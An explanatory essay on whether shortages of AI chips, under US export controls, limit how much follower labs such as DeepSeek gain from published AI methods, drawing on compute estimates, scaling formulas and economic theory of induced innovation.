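# How far a shortage of compute limits what rivals gain from published AI ideas

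## What a developer needs besides the idea, and what the export controls restrict

New AI methods spread between companies, and between the United States and China in both directions, through papers, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. Computing power, or compute, moves far less freely because it sits in data centres full of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and since October 2022 US export controls have required a licence to sell the most powerful of them to China. A follower, meaning a developer or country behind the leader, can therefore know how the leader builds its models and still lack the machines to do the same. How useful that knowledge is without the machines matters to companies, and to governments that hope to keep a national lead or close one.

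Suppose two labs read the same paper on the same day. The paper describes a way to train a language model to a given standard with a third of the usual compute. Lab A has eight times as many chips as lab B. Both can adopt the method and train better models, but lab B may end up no closer to lab A than it was before.

### Units

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model they usually estimate it like this:

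training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of the network process each token, so only the parameters used for that token count.

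The numbers are larger for real models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. It also gives an openly speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) take a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for Nvidia's H800 chip and assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of it. At 25%, a run of R1's size takes about 4.5 million chip-hours, which costs $7 million to $13.5 million at their rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The run would take lab B 94 days if it had 2,000 of these chips, and lab A 12 days with 16,000.

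A new method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the new one achieves with 10²⁴, the gain is 3. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by such gains, so 10²⁴ FLOP used with the new method count as 3 × 10²⁴.

Now give the method to both labs. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, lab B goes from 1 to 3 and lab A from 8 to 24. Lab B has improved, but it is still short of where lab A stood before the paper came out, and the ratio is still eight. Epoch AI makes the same point about a ten-fold gap. The sum comes out differently if lab A invented the method and was already using it. Then the ratio was 24 before the paper, and copying brings it down to eight. Copying removes the part of a gap that came from ideas and leaves the part that came from chips. (All this assumes a gain that is the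 same at every scale, which does not hold for every technique.)

### From the paper to a model in use

A lab first trains a model a fraction of the size of its real ones, with and without the new method, and compares the two. It runs this test because the paper seldom shows whether the method will work with the lab's own data, settings and chips, which differ from those used in the paper. The lab then tests the method on progressively larger models, since a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one. Each larger test takes more compute. The lab commits to the main training run only after these tests. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Finally, the lab runs the finished model for its users, which is called inference.

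The best public figures on how compute divides among these stages are in dollars. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of released models, including reinforcement learning. They made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that disclosed their finances to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments at all scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Denain and Wu do not split it between small tests and large ones. MiniMax's share is higher because it includes Hailuo, a family of video models whose training costs are very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the share is about 12%.

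A follower that could simply copy should be able to skip most of the experiments, and these figures don't clearly show either company doing so. OpenAI spent roughly 15 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai on final training runs, but about 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai on everything else in research. These ratios are rough, because the periods don't quite match and experiments tend to use rented chips less efficiently than final runs do. They still suggest that a lab with little compute is at least as short of it for testing ideas as for final training runs.

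Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 turning its existing V3 model into R1, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) by Hugging Face, which hosts most openly released models. That is a few per cent of the cost of the whole run calculated above. It is not a good guide to the cost of later models, because teaching a model to reason across many kinds of task takes large-scale reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI notes.

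Serving users takes about as much compute as all the research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If OpenAI's 2024 proportions still held in 2025, its final training runs used only about a twentieth of its compute. In a lab with few chips, every experiment takes compute away from serving customers.

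### The controls

US export controls restrict chips, not published papers. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second and its "total processing performance" was at least 4,800 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The performance score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

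Nvidia therefore had to get under only one of the thresholds to sell in China. Its H800, released in March 2023, kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but had less link bandwidth. It was also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. Slower links hurt in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results and wait for one another. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in the year or so that sales were allowed.

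In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth test and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, which barred sales of the H800 to China. For its next Chinese chip, the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic speed rather than bandwidth, to about 15% of the contemporary H200's, and kept the memory fast. A chip that generates text spends much of its time reading from memory, so ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably stronger than the H100 for inference. It should also suit reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of generating attempts. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, with a combined arithmetic capacity equal to only 224,000 H100s. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the H20 too (Fortune, 2025), and sales stopped. The US government began granting licences that August in return for 15% of the revenue. According to Hugging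 Face, Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies to cancel their Nvidia orders.

The H200 has the H100's arithmetic with more and faster memory. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, with a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the rules on 15 January. Officials now judge applications case by case for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, where before they presumed refusal. The exporter must certify, among other things, that

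- shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within 50% of its US shipments;
- American customers will face no delay;
- the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

H200 sales to China were slow to start. A US official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold none there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In mid-May about ten Chinese companies held licences but had received no chips, partly because of Beijing's own security concerns (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). The first chips had arrived by late August and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). Sales under licence then jumped to $2.4 billion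 in the quarter to 25 October, after which Nvidia stopped shipping without explaining why (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive gave the sales figure but not the number of chips, which would be about 80,000 at an assumed $30,000 each.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States scores 23.6 times as high as the H20 and 3.54 times as high as the H200. The rules would permit H200 sales to China, but shipments have halted, so the smaller gap no longer reflects what Chinese companies can order.

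On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department also confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips still covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023 the requirement has applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Some exporters wondered whether it had lapsed after the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a newer, worldwide set of chip rules. Advanced chips for a Chinese company's own data centre need a licence whether the data centre is in Malaysia or Shanghai. Until November 2026, the rules left Chinese companies largely free to rent time on chips that others owned abroad.

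### How much compute each country has

Estimates of national compute usually come in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. They vary widely, mostly because they count different things. ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers only chips that companies own and excludes smuggled ones. A later Epoch AI count, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to trace which country chips ended up in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts individual large machines by location, and its data cover only 10–20% of world capacity.

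| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by country where they ended up, Chinese-made ones included | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips owned; none smuggled or rented | over 70% (five largest cloud and internet companies) | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk, undated | Chips owned, smuggled and rented abroad | no figure | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the world total |
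| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Large AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million) consists of about 460,000 that Chinese companies bought legally, 450,000 smuggled, 900,000 Chinese-made and just over a million rented abroad. Without the smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 7% of the world total, not far from the 5% in Epoch AI's ownership count. Among the chips in China, the number smuggled is the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

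None of the four figures measures what matters most here, the number of chips usable for large training runs. Huawei's chips may run slower than rated, and Epoch AI observes that the leading Chinese developers have never relied mainly on domestic chips, although Baidu and Ant Group have trained models on them. Without the Chinese-made chips and the H20s, ChinaTalk's total falls to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents in China, plus whatever part of the rented million can be used for training. ChinaTalk doubts that much of it can, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That reason is unconvincing, because the chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside a data centre, and only instructions and results need to travel to China. The more serious obstacle seems to be that the rented capacity is scattered over many sites and owners.

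By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The whole stock in China, shared by many companies, was about 1.8 million on ChinaTalk's numbers. Lab A's eight-fold advantage is thus close to the ratio between the two countries but small for a ratio between labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American labs' advantage at ten to a hundred times, in remarks reported in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese chipmaking will not change this soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

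People who accept roughly these numbers still disagree about what a follower can do with a published idea. Some think compute is the deciding factor, because a shared idea benefits each lab in proportion to the compute that lab has to use it. Others think ingenuity makes up for missing chips, because scarcity pushes engineers towards methods that need fewer of them. Still others think the follower's research capacity is the deciding factor, because a lab needs its own skilled people and experience to recognise and use what others have found, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

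## The view that compute decides who gains from a shared idea

People who think compute decides who gains from a shared idea start from the premise that ideas spread easily. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances, so America's advantage in compute gives it better models.

The best-known version of this view is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei argued that export controls on chips had become more important. DeepSeek had just released R1, Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%, and some commentators had concluded that the controls were pointless if a Chinese company could do so much with so little. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has an interest in the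 conclusion.

The argument starts from the observation that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In Amodei's made-up figures, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A new method lowers the spending needed for a given result. A 2x "compute multiplier", Amodei's term for a compute-equivalent gain of 2, cuts the price of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. Because a smarter model is worth so much to them, they spend the same sum or more on training a better one instead of keeping the savings. Amodei therefore expected both American and Chinese labs to use DeepSeek's methods in training runs costing billions, where the labs with more chips would still have the advantage.

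Amodei also thought DeepSeek's savings were ordinary. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level falls about four-fold a year, and he judged V3, the model underneath R1, to be about two-fold behind American models from a year before. Multiplying the two figures, a training bill one eighth the size would have been on trend. With Epoch AI's estimate of about three-fold a year for training methods alone, the expected saving would have been six-fold. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* reaches the same conclusion from prices. By early 2025, it says, the final run for a model at the level of GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3.

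Amodei attributed R1 to timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He called this a temporary "crossover point" that would pass as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. He was forecasting that labs with few chips would fall behind on reasoning models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

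The shifting curve has a more formal version, which is older than R1. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer's investment i, in dollars, buys a compute budget b, in operations, and the budget yields a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for how much compute a dollar buys, and f_a for how much performance current methods get out of that compute. Both improve over time, and a published technique improves f_a. Performance is directly measurable, for example as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Capability is what the model can do in the real world, and a new capability can appear quite suddenly once performance passes some level.

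A technique that makes AI development more efficient has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets higher performance for the same money. Because the same technique produces both effects, one that helps followers catch up with today's models usually helps the leader build better ones too.

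Pilz and colleagues describe three developers of different sizes, none of whom can at first build a model with some "Capability X". An efficiency gain lets the largest investor build one, a further gain lets a company with a moderate budget do the same, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest investor has gone well beyond X.

In the earlier example, a shared technique took the leader from 8 units of effective compute to 24 and the follower from 1 to 3. Suppose Capability X requires 2.5 units. Before the technique is published, only the leader has Capability X. Afterwards the follower has it too, even though the leader still has eight times as much effective compute.

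How much the follower has gained depends on what X is for. If X is the ability to find security holes in banking software or to help design a pathogen, the follower now has what it needs, and the leader's 24 units help only if they can produce a defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that they always can, particularly in biology, where attack may be much easier. X is also just as useful to a hospital that needs it, even if a better model exists elsewhere. But if the two labs compete for the same customers, the follower may have gained very little, because the leader has improved too.

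The earlier sums covered a technique that was new to both labs and one that the leader had kept secret. The table adds one that the follower found first:

| Who had it first | Leader and follower before sharing | Ratio | Leader and follower after sharing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 and 1 | 8 | 24 and 3 | 8 |
| The leader, in secret | 24 and 1 | 24 | 24 and 3 | 8 |
| The follower, in secret | 8 and 3 | 2.7 | 24 and 3 | 8 |

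A follower that publishes its own discovery loses the ground it had gained on the leader, so DeepSeek's habit of publishing looks generous. The same methods would have produced a stronger model on more hardware, and Heim and Huang, writing for ChinaTalk in January 2025, were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Leading labs probably keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary for the American policy research institute RAND, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim acknowledge that American labs may already have had DeepSeek's methods when DeepSeek published them. If so, those labs gained nothing from the papers, and the gap that DeepSeek had partly closed was larger than outsiders could see.

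### What widens or narrows the gap

The basic model assumes that each developer's investment stays constant, that everyone gets every improvement, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Investment has grown fastest among the leading developers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. This growth widens the gap between the leaders and other developers, as do secret methods and the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. Pilz and colleagues also warn that compute alone doesn't guarantee a good model, because large training runs require skilled engineers.

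Followers can also avoid the cost of training if a leader releases its model for anyone to download, sells access to it, or has it stolen. A follower with access can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Epoch AI considers this the follower's best option and weakly guesses that it shrinks a ten-fold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. It thinks copying published methods helps less, because the leader copies too. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

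A leader's advantage also shrinks when it has little room left to improve. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further gains are worth almost nothing, while followers can still approach the same accuracy. Pilz and colleagues expect some leaders to stay dominant even then, by tying customers to their other products or spreading their costs over more users. In financial trading or litigation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a very small lead can still be worth a great deal.

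The chip ratio can change as well. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly or 3 if it grows fast. Strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. On these projections, the growth of Chinese chipmaking affects the 2030 ratio at least as much as American rules do.

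### Why cheaper training can raise spending on chips

Amodei's claim that labs never pocket their savings is a claim about demand, and it could be wrong. If a model of a given quality needs a third of the compute, developers might buy a third of the chips. After R1 came out, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases its total use. An essay that Epoch AI published soon afterwards supports Nadella's view of AI but rejects the paradox as evidence for it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total use. Water consumption has often risen with efficiency, but more fuel-efficient cars have mostly saved fuel.

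What matters is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else that people could buy. It measures how strongly buyers shift towards something when its relative price falls: at an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in relative price raises the relative quantity by about 2%. A more efficient method works like a price cut for AI. Suppose a firm spends $100 on AI and $900 on everything else, mainly staff, and a new method cuts the price of what AI does for it to a third. If its total budget stays the same and the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of AI spending to other spending changes by a factor of 3^(σ − 1):

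- at σ = 2 the ratio triples, and the firm spends $250 on AI;
- at σ = 1 it still spends $100;
- at σ = 0.5 it spends about $60.

Chip prices are unchanged, so spending on AI roughly tracks the number of chips in use. Better methods therefore raise demand for chips if the price elasticity of demand for AI is above one, and reduce it if the elasticity is below one.

Epoch AI's evidence that AI is above one is that spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousand-fold while efficiency improved rapidly. This refutes the idea that efficiency always cuts spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, because investors had other reasons to buy chips. AI could also follow the path of ordinary computing, whose share of the economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 and then fell, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects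 AI to avoid this decline if it can do people's jobs, since wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%. It expects spending to fall if AI stalls at the level of chatbots.

If the elasticity is above one, both labs want more chips after learning the new technique, but export controls let only the leader buy them freely. Suppose the technique triples the effective compute of each chip, and the leader doubles its stock from 8 units to 16 while the follower stays at 1. The leader then has 48 units of effective compute and the follower has 3, so the ratio between them has risen from eight to sixteen even though the technique helped both equally. If the elasticity is below one, the leader has less use for extra chips and the follower's shortage matters less.

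### Compute as a source of ideas

Many who hold this view add that developing new techniques also takes compute. Heim and Huang observe that DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, and probably needed that much hardware to find its efficient methods by trial and error. This suggests that a lab without many chips may struggle to discover such methods itself.

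They also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the company's problem was "the embargo on high-end chips" and had never been money. In another statement they quote, Liang said that his side needed twice the computing power for the same result, and that getting less out of its data doubled the requirement again. They present this as an admission of a four-fold disadvantage in compute, but it describes a four-fold gap in methods, on top of any gap in chips. That suggests ideas were spreading less freely than the compute view assumes.

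Lin and Heim of RAND argue that a shortage of compute does not lead to better ideas. If it did, they say, start-ups with little compute would lead the field, but the leaders are companies with over $500 million of chips. This comparison is weak evidence, because start-ups are usually short of staff and data too.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) states the argument most fully. It describes better algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More chips allow more experiments, which lead to more improvements, and the process speeds up as AI models do more of the research. If that is right, the leader's advantage in effective compute should exceed its advantage in chips as long as it can keep its findings secret.

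Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, roughly estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. It may do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers learn less from ten thousand experiments run at once than from the same number run in sequence. The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule an eight-fold advantage in chips would make research a little under three times as fast. Alibaba's Lin Junyang described a much larger gap in compute, of ten to a hundred times.

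Compute may decide who leads, but the size of the lead is much less certain and also depends on how much leaks. *2028* holds that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, the use of American chips abroad and unauthorised distillation. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also says that "it all comes down to compute", but in its scenario China stays only three to six months behind through 2028 because it steals both methods and finished models.

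Critics reply that the gap has shrunk under the controls. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from Asia Society, estimates that it fell from 12 to 14 months to two to three months by 2026. Anthropic attributes the closeness to Chinese talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. That explanation is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test without knowing how much each factor contributed.

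Export controls might be worthwhile even if talent matters more than compute, because a government can withhold chips more easily than published methods. Testifying for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. Amodei has continued to support the controls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he called them a major contributor to the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he again asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, in an essay urging the industry to slow down.

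### What an eight-fold advantage is worth

The main objection is that an eight-fold advantage in effective compute can come to matter less even if the ratio stays the same. On Amodei's made-up curve, every ten-fold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so an eight-fold advantage adds about 18. If the follower solves 40% of coding tasks, the leader solves 58%. A shared idea that triples both developers' effective compute raises each score by nearly 10 points and leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. But no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. If the leader starts at 95% and the follower at 77%, the first such idea takes them to 100% and about 87%, and a second takes the follower to 96%. Most customers would then hardly notice the difference, although the follower still has an eighth of the leader's effective compute. Diminishing returns to compute can have a similar effect well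 before scores reach any ceiling.

The leader can move on to harder tasks, and if the view is right, it will usually be the first to do them. This helps the leader only as long as someone will pay for those tasks. A law firm may want the best model it can get, but a model from two generations ago may be good enough for a company that sorts customer emails.

Heim answers by comparing how many copies of a model each country can run. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected China to match American models that year but argued that this would not be decisive. A country with few chips can still put enough of them into one good model, but it can't make many such models or run them for many people. Heim credits the United States with roughly ten times China's compute and therefore ten times as many AI "employees", although the shares of total compute given in the same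 article, 77% and 12%, put the ratio closer to six. With equally good models, the leader in the example could run eight copies for each one the follower ran, however close both were to 100%.

A Chinese model as good as the best American one would therefore be strong evidence against Amodei's version of the view, but almost none against Heim's. The number of copies matters more for some uses than for others. Heim and Huang expect a shortage of compute to hamper mass surveillance, which needs models running at enormous scale, but to make much less difference to an application with a single user.

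## The view that scarcity breeds efficiency and ideas close the gap

People who doubt that compute is decisive usually make two claims. The first is that published ideas bring a developer with less compute close enough to the leader for most purposes, whether or not it invents anything itself. The second is that a shortage of chips leads that developer to invent better methods than it would have found with plenty. Either claim could be true without the other, since a lab that only copies might still end up close to the leader, and a very inventive lab might still fall behind a rival with ten times the hardware.

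### How a small budget could come close enough

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), makes the most developed case that copying is enough. It argues that "meek" models, whose developers have small, fixed budgets, should eventually perform almost as well as the best models, because each extra unit of training compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

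The measure of performance here is loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. For a run that balances model size and data well, the formula is

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks by 30% with every ten-fold increase in compute. At a loss of 2.55 a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%, and at 1.7 about 18%.

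Suppose a leader and a follower each start with a $1,000 training run, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods get 2.8 times as much out of that compute. The follower goes on spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, and its effective compute grows 14-fold. The formula then gives these losses:

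| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 14 | $55 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.04 |

By year 14 the leader spends 55 million times as much as the follower and has very little to show for it in loss. The gap is widest at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

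Gundlach and colleagues put the gap's peak in the early to mid-2020s for a developer that kept to the budget of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for perhaps $25,000 to $50,000. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

They also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal judge would need to decide, with a 5% risk of error, which model predicts better. The number is 2.65 divided by the gap, or about 13 tokens in year 3 and 65 in year 14. It rises as the models become more alike. Even 65 tokens is only two or three sentences, but a human reader would need far more.

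Lab A's fixed eight-fold advantage is a milder case, in which lab B's reducible loss is always 38% higher. With 10²⁴ FLOP for lab B and 8 × 10²⁴ for lab A, the formula gives a gap of 0.056. A shared idea that triples both labs' effective compute narrows the gap to 0.047, even though the compute ratio is still eight. On Amodei's made-up curve, the same idea left the gap unchanged. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which curve better describes what people want from a model.

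The calculation assumes that every improvement reaches the follower. Secrecy and export controls block some improvements, which slows the follower without necessarily stopping it. If the follower kept its original chips and gained only from better methods, its reducible loss would still fall, by 15% a year instead of 19%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, finds that convergence occurs as long as some progress keeps reaching the follower, though it may take a very long time.

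I would be more worried about the kind of learning that the formula covers.

 

Gundlach and colleagues' result is about models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text. They are unsure whether it carries over to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, quickly approached the best score of any model. But prices reflect competition as well as compute. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow.

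### When small differences in loss matter

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. The longest task that the model completes with probability q then has about

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. A model with an error rate of 1% has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 0.5% has an even chance of finishing 139. Halving the error rate doubles the length, however low the rate already is.

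Fogelson and colleagues assume that the error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss. On that assumption, the leader in the table can do tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can in year 3, 7 times as long in year 10 and 16 times as long in year 14, even though the gap in loss shrinks for most of that time. For labs A and B, the ratio stays at 1.38. When lab B's model can work for 10 hours, lab A's can work for almost 14, and when shared ideas have raised lab B's to 100 hours, lab A's can work for 138.

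They call a measure of performance P "meek" if the difference between leader and follower eventually disappears:

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

Here C₀ is the compute both start with, a is the follower's yearly growth factor, and b is the leader's larger one. Every measure with a ceiling is meek, including the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. A smoothly growing measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Raising compute ten-billion-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP, raises log log C by only about a tenth.

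Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the model's code after every few hours of work, wants each piece to be right, and will eventually notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible and will keep preferring the leader's model.

Many business users seem to be closer to the first engineer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, as saying that Chinese models do about three quarters of engineering tasks "reasonably well" and cost a fifth as much as American ones. If all tasks cost the same on American models, a firm that moved those tasks to Chinese models would cut its bill by 60%. The American labs would keep the hardest quarter of the work,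 for which they can probably charge the most.

Fogelson and colleagues expect export controls only to delay a follower in capabilities where performance has a ceiling, but to sustain a lasting gap in those where it has none.

### What economic theory predicts about scarcity

The second claim, that scarcity improves a lab's own ideas, is much older than AI. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, people look for inventions that use less of it. Higher wages, for example, encourage people to invent labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation. By the same reasoning, a lab with few chips has a reason to look for methods that need fewer.

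Having more compute can also strengthen the incentive to save it. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes a price effect, which encourages inventions for scarce inputs, from a market size effect, which encourages inventions for abundant ones. Because OpenAI has far more chips, a method that saves 10% of a year's research compute would be worth about $500 million to OpenAI, at its 2024 spending, and about $22 million to Z.ai, although Z.ai may find each chip harder to replace.

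The balance depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Let σ now stand for the elasticity of substitution between chips and engineers in AI development. In the basic version of Acemoglu's model, technology that gets more out of chips, relative to technology that gets more out of engineers, is in the long run proportional to

(chips / engineers)^(σ − 1)

Now cut the number of chips per engineer to an eighth:

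- at σ = 0.5 the ratio rises 2.8-fold, so research turns strongly towards saving chips;
- at σ = 1 it stays the same;
- at σ = 2 it falls to an eighth, so research turns away from chips.

Scarcity therefore leads to chip-saving methods only if engineers are a poor substitute for chips, which is also when a chip shortage does the most damage. A lab that could easily use engineers instead would lose little from the shortage and would have little reason to invent ways of saving chips.

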